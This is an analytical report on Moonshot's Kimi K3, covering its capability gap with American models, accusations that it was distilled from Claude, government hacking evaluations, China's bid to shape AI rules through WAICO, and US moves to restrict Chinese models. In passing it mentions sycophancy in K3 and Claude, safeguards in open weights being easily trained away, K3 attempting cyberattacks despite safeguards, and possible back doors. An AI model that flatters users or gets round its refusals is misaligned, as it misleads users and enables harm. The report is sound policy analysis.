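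Using the first results from Epoch and Moonshot, scaling01 calculated an ECI of 155.5 for K3. That was slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February, 5.3 months before K3, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March, 4.4 months before K3. K3 was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. The best single estimate is near 5.3 months, because K3's score was much closer to that of GPT-5.3-Codex.

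The same method gives a very different result on the Intelligence Index, a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months. K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days before it, and Fable 5, released 37 days before it. In another calculation, scaling01 drew smooth trend lines through each country's best models over time and measured the distance between the lines.

| | Gap from the nearest American models | Gap between trend lines |
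|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The choice of index makes more difference here than the choice of method. Scores on the two indexes usually rise together, so scaling01 used K3's Intelligence Index score to predict an ECI of 158.3, nearly three points above the 155.5 calculated from its benchmark results. This suggests that K3 was better at the agent work and coding that dominate the Intelligence Index than at the wider range of tasks in ECI, which is consistent with its poor results in mathematics. The evidence is weak, however, because the difference is within the margin of error.

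ECI is the better measure of general ability, but the Intelligence Index is more relevant to a company that wants a model to build websites and spreadsheets. For that company, the gap may have been only weeks.

These figures are all less precise than they look. The 90% interval for K3's ECI runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the interval spans almost four months of progress. Dividing the 4.5-point difference between K3 and Fable 5, which scored 160, by 14 points a year gives a gap of 3.8 months, though the same K3 score also produced estimates of 5.3 and 6.1 months.

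Gaps given in percent are even less informative. In June, before K3 came out, Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at a record low of 6%, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). K3 scored 5% lower than Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index and 3% lower on ECI, yet the ECI gap is longer in months. ECI has no natural zero, so percentage gaps on it are meaningless, and percentage gaps on any index depend on how hard its tests are.

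### Four months, six or eight

Mowshowitz thought that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and most likely six. He started from the benchmarks and lengthened the gap because he expected K3 to do worse in practice than on tests. Few people had been able to use the model yet, so he had little practical experience to base this on. In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, Lambert (2026) suggested a gap of three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had debated before.

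Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research whom Mowshowitz cites, put the gap at about eight months. He had looked at mathematics problems that a model must answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Results on these problems give some idea of how good a model is after pre-training alone. K3 scored about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, which were almost 14 and 8 months old. Greenblatt thought K3 had other advantages, so his overall estimate was at the short end of that range.

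Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, found K3 "pretty much on par with the best public models of Q1 2026" on agentic coding tasks. That quarter began six and a half months before K3's launch and ended three and a half months before it, so Ball was placing K3 months behind the best public models, which fits Mowshowitz's estimate well. Although Ball worked for a competitor, he was more generous to K3 than Greenblatt, who did not work for one.

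Much of the disagreement is about which ability to measure. K3 was weeks behind the best American models at building web pages, or even ahead of them. It was a few months behind at coding as an agent and probably eight months or more behind at unaided mathematical reasoning. The best estimate of the overall gap seems to be five or six months, give or take a couple of months.

That is short by past standards, though not unprecedented. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. In May 2026, it also compared open models with closed ones and found that the open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, so K3's lag was not clearly shorter than that of earlier open models.

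Official estimates vary in the same way. CAISI used a broad set of benchmarks to estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found the same model comparable on 70 short hacking tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which was only five months older. The two results are consistent, because a model can be five months behind on hacking and eight months behind in general.

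### The models that nobody could buy

Mowshowitz considered K3 clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. That would put China more than three months behind the best publicly known model. Anthropic's staff had been able to use a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, as scaling01 points out. If that version was about as good as the one announced in April, Anthropic had a better model than K3 almost five months before K3 came out.

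That comparison is slightly unfair to Moonshot, which also used its model before releasing it. Moonshot reports that late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimizing code for its chips. A fair comparison of private models would use the dates when both labs finished theirs, which outsiders don't know. American labs also spend longer on safety testing before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true gap.

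To measure the gap in time, scaling01 extended trends on ECI to estimate when a Chinese lab would match Mythos Preview. Moonshot's own trend gave a date of late December 2026, eight and a half months after Anthropic's announcement. The trend for all Chinese models gave March 2027, or 11 months after. These forecasts assume that both countries keep improving at their past speed. They also depend on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, because Epoch had not published one.

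So K3 could be weeks behind the best public model in some kinds of work and still need most of a year to match the best model overall, including unreleased ones. Customers care mostly about public models, but governments worried about hacking or military use have more reason to care about the unreleased ones.

### Tests of hacking ability

In May, Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Tests of those abilities suggest that K3 did not prove him wrong, although Axios implied that it had by noting that the model came out only ten weeks after his estimate.

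The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking but was far below the best American models. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 got a little over halfway on average, compared with about a third of the way for GLM-5.2, while the best American models nearly finished. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that K3 persisted through long tasks and recovered from failed approaches much better than earlier open-weight models, but it completed nothing in Irregular's hardest set of tasks.

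The two institutes did not convert their results into months. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error is larger than for the other models. They updated the assessment on 12 August, after Moonshot released the weights, and still called the results preliminary.

In a study of earlier open models, AISI measured in months how far they lagged behind closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 tasks, then found the closed model with the most similar success rate. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, where a model has to combine many skills over a long attack, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI said it would test K3 in the same way once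 the weights were released.

Its researchers also warned against assuming the trend would continue. GLM-5.2 had matched models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought some of the largest advances in hacking AISI had ever measured. Open models could stay four months behind for a year, then fall much further behind when they had to match an advance that large. This may explain why K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but was still so far behind the leaders.

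### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

American officials accused Moonshot of distilling leading American models to build K3. Anthropic had already accused the company in February. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and says the company targeted Claude's agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and image understanding. These are also among K3's strengths. Only Anthropic has the records, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The exchanges also all took place months before K3.

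K3's manner is weaker evidence of distillation. Mowshowitz noted that it scored close to Claude on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users that they are "absolutely right", and wondered whether distillation was the cause. One early user thought that K3 had absorbed much of what made recent Claude models both clever and difficult. But the web now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, so a model can pick up Claude's habits from ordinary training data without its developer querying Claude.

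K3's weakness at hacking also fits the accusation. Anthropic and OpenAI block many requests about cyberattacks, so a lab that learned from their models' answers would learn much less about hacking than about other kinds of coding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this explanation, and Mowshowitz found it interesting, but UK AISI and CAISI did not propose it. The weakness could also mean that Moonshot left attacks out of its training data, or that K3 is worse at long and difficult reasoning. K3's mathematics results are independent evidence of worse reasoning.

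Mowshowitz was confident that Moonshot had distilled Claude and thought that much of the material probably came from Fable 5. A large contribution from Fable 5 is unlikely, because the withdrawal in June meant that Anthropic had sold it for only about 19 days before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used some of Fable 5's answers in the last stage of post-training, but it had much more time to learn from older models, such as those in Anthropic's February complaint.

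CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Chinese ministry's statement as Beijing's first direct response to the accusations about K3. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. The second claim is largely true, since labs everywhere train small models on the outputs of their own larger ones. But it doesn't address the complaint, which is about using a competitor's model without permission.

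Distillation probably explains a modest part of K3's ability. Even if each of the 3.4 million exchanges had contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 34 billion tokens, while developers pre-train large models on trillions. A model could learn how to plan a task or use a tool from 34 billion tokens, but they could not replace pre-training. Ball did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. Mowshowitz called it "nothing close to the whole story" and pointed out that K3 is so much larger than earlier open models that one would expect a big improvement even without distillation.

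If Greenblatt is right, post-training narrowed K3's gap with the best American models by perhaps a few months, through both distillation and Moonshot's own methods. Chinese labs have also improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since the autumn of 2025. According to scaling01, this could be because of distillation, because labs trained their models for well-known tests, or because it is easier to repeat advances that others have already made.

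### From K3.1 Pro to December 2026

Chinese models looked closest to matching American ones in October. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Two weeks later, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Willison noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected K3.1 Pro to become the best open-weight model in the world as soon as Moonshot released the weights.

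K3.1 Pro's score of 55 is not comparable with K3's 57, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index since July. Like K3, K3.1 Pro used a lot of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) records that the model used 150 million output tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

At the end of October, Artificial Analysis replaced much of the index, adding real software engineering, scientific research, harder reasoning and more private tests. By early December, K3.1 Pro's score had dropped to 47 and its rank had fallen from fourth to twelfth, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. These figures come from Qi (祁, 2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?").

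K3.1 Pro had been three points behind the leader in October and was now 18 behind, though the model itself had not changed. Part of the difference came from new American models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in mid-November. The rest came from the harder tests. Qi, an AI entrepreneur in China, thought the new index was fairer because it measures long and difficult work instead of stored knowledge, and suspected that it had exposed weaknesses that older benchmarks had hidden. One would expect such a drop if Clark was right that Moonshot had tuned its models to well-known tests, but also if Chinese models were simply weaker at the hardest tasks, as K3 had been in mathematics.

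Converting the 18-point gap into months would require knowing when an American model would first have scored 47 on the new tests. Qi considered whether the gap had grown only because the Americans had released their models more recently, but thought a more lasting change was under way. American labs now use their best models to help develop the next ones, and they are trying to stop competitors from learning from those models. A lab that relied partly on distillation would have less to copy and a weaker model to help with its own research.

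Other observers also thought China was losing ground. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and the American crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be longer than the average gap since 2023, but well short of the widest gap Epoch AI recorded, which was 14 months.

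## The argument that strong models give China a say over AI rules

The fullest version of the argument that Kimi K3 helps China write AI rules is Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a comment that the London foreign-policy institute published on 13 August. Its premises and conclusion are roughly these:

1. China's models are good, cheap and free to download, so they win users around the world.
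2. Having so many users gives the Chinese government standing when it proposes rules for AI.
3. Through WAICO, China and the countries of the Global South can turn that standing into norms and rules.
4. So China can help to set the rules that govern AI.

Chatham House adds a claim about what would happen otherwise. Without the models, it argues, China's attempts to lead AI governance "would lack traction".

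Most of the evidence in the comment supports the first premise. K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a combined benchmark, behind two Claude models, and people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. On the second premise, Chatham House claims only that this international footprint "helps reinforce" China's bid, and it gives no example of a government that accepted a Chinese position on AI because its companies or citizens used a Chinese model. Its evidence for the third is that WAICO has 29 founders and that a Chinese official said privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership vastly, mostly in the Global South.

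Chatham House says China will provide the 5,000 training places through the new cooperation centres, but Xi listed the places and the centres as separate pledges in his speech. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection from the Asia Society in New York (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), also treats them as separate. The difference matters a little because China could start the training without waiting for the centres.

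The comment also describes all 29 founders, including Russia, as countries of the Global South, which is a loose use of the term. Russia's signature is also poor evidence that strong models give China a say over AI rules, because the two countries were resisting American-led institutions together long before either had a good language model.

### China won support before it had famous models

In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus China's resolution on AI capacity-building. China therefore had some international support when few people abroad had heard of its models. Founding an organization requires more commitment from governments than adopting a non-binding resolution, so the models may have helped more with WAICO.

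K3 can't have influenced the founding members' decision to join, because they signed on the day Moonshot launched it, and governments settle the text of a treaty well before the ceremony. The eight countries that signed two weeks later had time to notice K3, but probably not to change their foreign policy because of it. If any model helped bring in members, it was more likely R1 or one of the Qwen models, which people had been using for much longer.

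"Would lack traction" is therefore too strong. The weaker claim that good models make China's offer believable is easier to defend, since a country that promises to share its AI needs AI that others want.

### Wide use and influence

Cheap models do attract users. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told Axios that using a frontier model for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a July comment from Chatham House, cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

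Much of this evidence comes from American companies, and heavy use has won China very little influence over the American government. Washington stayed out of WAICO and was soon considering a ban on the models. But when Dean Ball of OpenAI predicted that the government would discourage companies from using Chinese models, developers and investors reacted furiously, according to Mowshowitz. Users can become a lobby for keeping a model available, which suits Beijing. These people were defending their own cheap tools, though, and had no evident interest in China's other ideas about governance.

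The argument may work better in countries without a leading AI lab, where Johanna Costigan thinks China's offers carry more weight. But she told DigiChina that the offers would face "severe obstacles" in practice. One is that Beijing still presents China as a developing country, which is harder to believe as its economic power grows. A model like K3 gives China more to offer poorer countries, but it also makes China look less like a developing country.

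K3's price is another difficulty. On ChinaTalk's podcast *Kimi and Xi*, Irene Zhang pointed out that the model cost more than earlier Chinese ones, a burden for the countries Xi was addressing. The host, Jordan Schneider, replied that the price wouldn't matter once Moonshot released the weights, but a government that runs the model itself still has to pay for dozens of chips. Smaller Chinese models are more realistic for most of these countries, so K3 may improve China's reputation more than it adds users.

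### Dependence on Chinese technology

Using Chinese models might change a government's position on AI rules in at least four ways. The government could come to depend on Chinese technology, adopt Chinese technical standards, take China more seriously in safety talks, or vote with China in international bodies. Kazakhstan is a good test case. It helped found WAICO, and its president praised the organization in Shanghai. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk learned on a tour of Chinese labs that a Chinese company was helping Kazakhstan build "sovereign AI", meaning AI that the country controls itself. She did not name the company or the model.

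In her firm's newsletter, Trivium China, Kendra Schaefer describes the AI race as a decade-long contest over whose "stack" the developing world will depend on and who sets the rules. A stack is the full set of technologies an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and apps. Paul Triolo similarly told Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, that China has a significant advantage because its technology costs less and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has already built networks across much of the developing world.

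However, open weights are a poor way to make another government dependent on China. A supplier has leverage only if it can withhold something, and nobody can take back a downloaded model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets Moonshot benefit from computing capacity that other companies have built. This helps K3 spread, but a customer who rents it from an American host depends on that host rather than on anyone in China. Beijing would have more leverage from supplying chips, cloud services, engineers and future versions of the model.

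Chinese labs also depend on other countries. Alvin Graylin reports in the Asia Society collection that chatbots and other text models earn little in China, so the labs increasingly rely on foreign customers for growth. He also heard that they still train their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. A country that hosts the data centres with those chips could put pressure on Chinese labs too.

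Clear evidence of dependence would be a government that changed its position on AI rules because China threatened to withdraw technology, or that kept quiet for fear that it would. China has used trade this way. Schneider recalled that within weeks of Xi's much-admired speech in favour of open trade at Davos in 2017, China was putting economic pressure on South Korea for hosting an American missile-defence system. Neither Schaefer nor Triolo cites a comparable case involving an AI model.

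The relevant questions in Kazakhstan are who owns and maintains the equipment, and whether the government could keep its AI running if the Chinese company left. The national supercomputer that Kazakhstan opened in July 2025 uses Nvidia chips, so Washington may be able to withhold at least as much as Beijing.

Governments will compare the two risks. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes two American offers: Pax Silica, a 24-country initiative to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, and a Commerce Department programme that promotes exports of American AI. But China may gain as much from the June order against Anthropic as from any model of its own. Politico reported that the order had "unnerved" executives because it undercut the promise of reliable access they were supposed to be selling.

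### Technical standards

Zweifel-Keegan argues that as countries adapt K3, test it and build tools around it, they come to rely on Chinese standards and do free research for Chinese developers. In similar contests over railways and electricity, the owners of the winning standards came out ahead in the long run. Ball made the same case for American open models in 2024, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the United States would almost certainly need to lead in open-source AI to set the global standard.

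So far K3 has brought few distinctively Chinese standards with it. A group of mostly American companies developed MXFP4, the compressed number format in which Moonshot stores most of the weights, and K3's method of reducing traffic between chips comes from Nvidia. Moonshot's API accepts requests in a format that OpenAI introduced, so a developer can often replace K3 with another model by changing a few lines of code. Anthropic keeps its weights private but created the Model Context Protocol, now a common way to connect models to databases and other tools, which suggests that a company can set a standard by publishing a useful specification without giving away its models.

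Hardware might spread Chinese standards more effectively. At WAIC, Triolo saw many Chinese chipmakers advertising systems as ready to run models from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. If a country bought such a system, its engineers would write software for Chinese chips, and switching to Nvidia would be expensive. But Triolo expects Moonshot to keep training its main models on Nvidia chips if it can get thousands of them, because they perform better and their software is more mature.

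A purchasing rule or national standard that required a specification from China or WAICO would be good evidence of this kind of influence. Kazakhstan passed its AI law in November 2025, eight months before WAICO was founded, so WAICO could influence only later regulations.

Graylin describes two readings of WAICO's purpose. On the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and lock in dependence before the UN produces anything binding. On the complementary reading, WAICO will offer training, data and computing power, much like the Global Fund for AI that the UN secretary-general has proposed. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. If so, a member could accept years of help without adopting any Chinese standards. He advises Western governments to take part in WAICO's technical work as observers, which would also make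 it harder for China to write the standards alone.

### A place in safety talks

Strong models may first change how China itself behaves, if Xiaomeng Lu is right that Xi paid more attention to AI's risks because China is close to the frontier. In DigiChina, she notes that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state called in 2025 for the UN to set binding limits on AI. She argues that China has a growing incentive to show such people that it shares their concerns, particularly in countries where it hopes to win users. She leaves open whether China would act on those concerns.

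Two visitors to the conference had different impressions of China's progress on AI safety. Triolo was struck by a growing network of safety institutes. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, runs a testing system called OpenCompass that covers hundreds of benchmarks. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand to test companies' models before release. Graylin reported that companies generally treat safety as obeying the rules, and that regulators still mostly use "safety" to mean security and control of information. Both may be right, since Triolo was mainly describing researchers, while Graylin was mainly describing companies and officials. The companies matter more for China's credibility because they decide what to release, and Moonshot published very little about K3's safeguards.

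A country can also earn credibility without making leading models. In its July comment, Chatham House argues that governing frontier AI will require "technical institutional credibility", and that Britain has this because of its AI Security Institute. The institute tests other countries' models and publishes the results.

Strong models give China a different kind of influence, the ability to make other countries' agreements fail. Suppose the American labs agreed never to release the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos. The agreement would protect people only until a Chinese lab released a similar model. Mowshowitz expected an open model to reach that level by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government stepped in. The United States therefore has a reason to negotiate with China even if it trusts nothing Chinese officials say about safety. This is the most convincing link between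 models and rules, but it doesn't depend on how many people use Chinese models, or on WAICO.

An American concession in exchange for Chinese restraint would be a sign that strong models give China a say over AI rules, as would a safety test that both governments recognized. Several people Graylin met in China suggested, without prompting, an international standard for safety testing modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

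Kazakhstan has no frontier lab, so it can't bargain in this way. It could still add to China's credibility by relying on Chinese safety tests when choosing models. But in late July, a Kazakh official looking for a government assessment of K3's hacking ability would have found one by Britain and the United States.

### Votes in international bodies

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, however good its AI is. The 37 countries that had signed WAICO's agreement by early August make up about 19% of UN members. China could win many more votes on issues that matter to developing countries, as it did in 2024. But General Assembly resolutions on AI aren't binding, so even a large majority could not regulate American labs.

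Showing that models win votes would require finding countries that adopted Chinese models and then sided with China on AI more often than before. Kazakhstan isn't good evidence because it borders China, trades heavily with it and helped to found the Shanghai Cooperation Organization with it in 2001, so it had plenty of reasons to join WAICO before any Chinese model was worth using. Russia, Belarus and Cuba also had plenty of reasons to join before then. A new member that used Chinese models widely but had not usually sided with Beijing would be much stronger evidence. Schaefer's condition for taking WAICO seriously, that a broader range of countries sign up, is therefore also a good test of whether models win votes.

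Members also have to keep the organization going. Schaefer doubts China's record on this, pointing to the many Chinese-led cooperative platforms that are now abandoned. These failures suggest that the third premise is the weakest. China can gather signatures quite easily, but a standard or a testing programme takes years of work by people who keep participating.

### Is openness a strategy?

Kristy Loke, a research fellow at MATS, an AI safety research programme, argues in the Asia Society collection that the Chinese state is committed to openness for the long term. She traces this commitment to 2018, when American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE persuaded Xi that China could not rely on buying core technologies abroad. China decided to make more of them at home while staying connected to foreign researchers and markets. The success of DeepSeek-V3 then encouraged officials to put openness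 at the centre of their AI policy, and Loke reads Xi's speech as the culmination of that change.

Loke's idea of openness includes sharing the know-how and infrastructure that others need to build and run their own AI, as well as releasing model weights. In her view, an American lead of a few months is not decisive, and the United States is losing friends and influence by concentrating on that lead and on containing China. Loke may be right about what Chinese leaders want, but she gives little evidence that other governments have changed their policies in response.

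People who follow the labs give a more ordinary explanation for the open releases. Lambert thinks Chinese companies first released their weights because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from customers around San Francisco. To his knowledge, no senior Chinese leader had spoken publicly about open-source AI before Xi's speech. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons. Ball thinks Beijing tolerates open releases mostly because it has not seen how powerful AI could become. His other reasons are China's usual export drive and a shortage of chips for serving customers. If he is right about the chips, open weights are partly an accidental result of American export controls.

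These accounts are compatible if companies began releasing weights for their own reasons and the government later saw a diplomatic use for the releases. But then the diplomacy depends on commercial decisions. A company that can earn more by selling access to a closed model has a reason to stop releasing weights, whatever Xi has promised other countries.

Mowshowitz also sees a strategy, though a more modest one than Loke's. In his post of 20 July, he denies that China has caught up, then guesses how Xi and the Communist Party think. In his account, they know they are behind in capability and computing power, so they deliberately follow fast, letting American labs lead and often distilling their models. They focus on efficiency and on spreading AI widely. They also recognize that openness helps them "both in diffusion and aura farming" (internet slang for cultivating an impressive image).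 Taking the lead would be difficult and expensive, and would take a while even if the United States paused.

Mowshowitz thinks Chinese leaders recognize serious security risks but are not yet convinced that AI will soon match or surpass people. In his view, they plan to benefit from openness for as long as they can and clamp down hard the moment they have to, as they did with Covid. He calls this "a highly reasonable strategy, given their position". He also says that Beijing did not directly push Alibaba to open its Qwen models again, but notes that he has no inside information.

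Mowshowitz does not discuss WAICO in the post, or whether strong models help China write rules. The post's only remark on Xi's speech, in a passage about Ball's comments, is that Xi had backed both open models and the need for control, and that K3 was "approaching the point where the contradictions become apparent". He therefore supports one part of Chatham House's argument, that openness brings China reach and prestige, and takes no position on the rest.

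His account also gives foreign governments a reason for caution. If Beijing would end open releases as soon as it saw a serious danger, they could keep the models they had but not count on getting new ones. Loke expects a milder response, with safety tests before release and different rules for different levels of risk, because China would lose the benefits of openness under a blanket ban.

### If K3 were six months behind

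The best estimate of K3's overall gap is close to six months, and most of the argument still holds with a gap of that size. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. They have caught up in adoption and global reach but generally remain behind in quality. An office that uses AI to translate letters or sort applications will hardly notice a six-month gap.

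But if a model six months behind is good enough, K3 was not a turning point. China already had such models in 2025, and American companies were sending most of their OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models before K3 came out. K3's high rankings brought China attention, and perhaps more invitations to speak about AI, but they can't explain influence that depends on models being cheap and good enough.

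A good American open model would threaten China's position more than a wider gap would. Schaefer thinks China has its opportunity largely because the United States offers no cheap, open alternative. That could change, as Nvidia has released the open-weight model Nemotron 3.5, and the American start-up Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model, Inkling, the day before K3's launch. Closed models can also compete on price. By October, OpenAI charged no more for GPT-6.1 Sol than Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro.

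The gap matters most in safety talks. If Chinese labs were three years behind, the United States could agree on limits with its allies and deal with China later. If they were six months behind, it would have very little time before Chinese labs reached the same level. Even so, China has less say over which dangers the talks address while it is behind, because American labs discover new abilities first and decide what to tell everyone else.

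### Using a model without accepting its maker's rules

A government that uses K3 is not obliged to support China's proposals. Europeans have relied on American software for decades, but the European Union still wrote its own data-protection law and AI Act. American companies must comply with both to sell in Europe. The EU gained influence over digital rules because its market is large, even though it did not have the best models.

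Governments can also apply their laws to Chinese companies whose models are used in their jurisdictions. Ball wondered whether California or the EU would try to make Moonshot follow their rules for frontier AI. Mowshowitz assumed that Moonshot would not comply in practice and that neither California nor the EU would act for now, but he saw a risk for businesses that use K3 commercially.

In July, Chatham House itself advised that British start-ups should keep using cheap Chinese models even if the United States restricted them, while the AI Security Institute should lead in testing what models can do. Britain would use Chinese technology and gain more say over the rules through its own expertise. That advice fits poorly with the second premise of the August comment, since British use of Chinese models would give Beijing no particular standing with the British government.

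A model's weights can still reflect some of its maker's rules. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) warns that Chinese models reflect political and ideological restrictions, which may influence AI systems in other countries. This can happen without a treaty or any agreement from those countries' governments. A school or newspaper that adopts such a model may get evasive answers about Taiwan or the 1989 killings in Beijing.

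This is easier to correct in an open-weight model than in a closed one. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But retraining a model as large as K3 takes money and skilled engineers, so a small ministry would probably leave it as it is. Governments that already censor their press may prefer it that way. If they also like China's approach to regulation, their support for Chinese rules would come from their politics rather than from K3.

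## American and Chinese moves to restrict open Chinese models

In his Shanghai speech, Xi praised open source and asked that AI stay "always under human control". The two aims conflict once a lab publishes the weights of a model that could do serious harm, because nobody can recall the weights and others can remove the safeguards.

Beijing may not see a conflict. Aqib Zakaria suggested on ChinaTalk's podcast that Chinese officials think of AI much as they think of the internet, as something to spread as widely as possible while maintaining good cybersecurity. That policy is sensible for a model no more dangerous than other software, but much riskier for one that can break into computer networks by itself.

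### How dangerous K3's weights were

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 that found this quick and easy. British and American testers found that even without such training, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

A week before Moonshot released K3's weights, Mowshowitz estimated a 10% chance that people would regret the release and about a 2% chance that it would be a serious mistake. Both figures were informal estimates. He thought the most likely outcome was a modest rise in ordinary kinds of trouble, too small to make anyone wish Moonshot had withheld the weights.

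His main reason was that K3 was less capable than Mythos. He thinks Mythos is unusually dangerous because it can combine many skills and carry out large-scale attacks by itself, while weaker models need someone to direct them. The official tests published three days later broadly support him, since K3 seldom completed a long attack by itself. Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought that open models as good as K3 made the world a bit more dangerous, but not enough for people to notice.

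Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, offered further reasons for calm. Running K3 takes a lot of hardware, cloud companies could refuse to serve hackers, and defenders with more money than the attackers might fix most flaws quickly. Zakaria was less sure that hardware would be an obstacle. He estimated its cost at a couple of million dollars, which many organizations and rich individuals can afford. Renting it would cost roughly $3,000 a day, if a criminal could find a willing supplier.

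K3's biological risks are harder to assess. One early user told Mowshowitz's readers that K3 had no safeguards on biology or virology, and Mowshowitz was concerned that nobody routinely tested whether open models would help with biological weapons. K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgment in computational biology, while Fable 5 refused most of the questions. Making a weapon takes much more than skill at analysing genetic data, but K3's score is a reason to test it for help with biological weapons.

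A small risk also adds up if labs keep taking it. If ten releases each had an independent 2% chance of being a serious mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 18%. The risk per release would probably grow too, because later models are more capable.

### What Washington considered

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration was showing signs that it could ban the most advanced Chinese models. The specific measures in the article were older. Officials had considered them in 2025:

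- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations to which Americans may not export controlled goods and technology without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory about threats from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
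- The White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and K3 gave the national security side a new argument. Not all of Axios' sources thought a ban was the goal. One expected a "slower and more durable" mix of purchasing rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American users. Another described a campaign to warn companies about poor security and possible back doors (hidden behaviour that a developer trains into a model) and to encourage the use of American open models instead.

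In June, a panel from several US government departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration did not act because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Within days of the Axios report, senior officials made distillation their public complaint. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser, had already promised a crackdown on it in an April memo, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. He now accused Moonshot of building a platform to distil American models on a large scale, but defended ordinary distillation and open models. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for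 such theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that by distinguishing theft from ordinary distillation and open models, the government could punish particular Chinese companies without restricting the open models American businesses relied on. Uren thought some Chinese companies seemed certain to be added to the Entity List.

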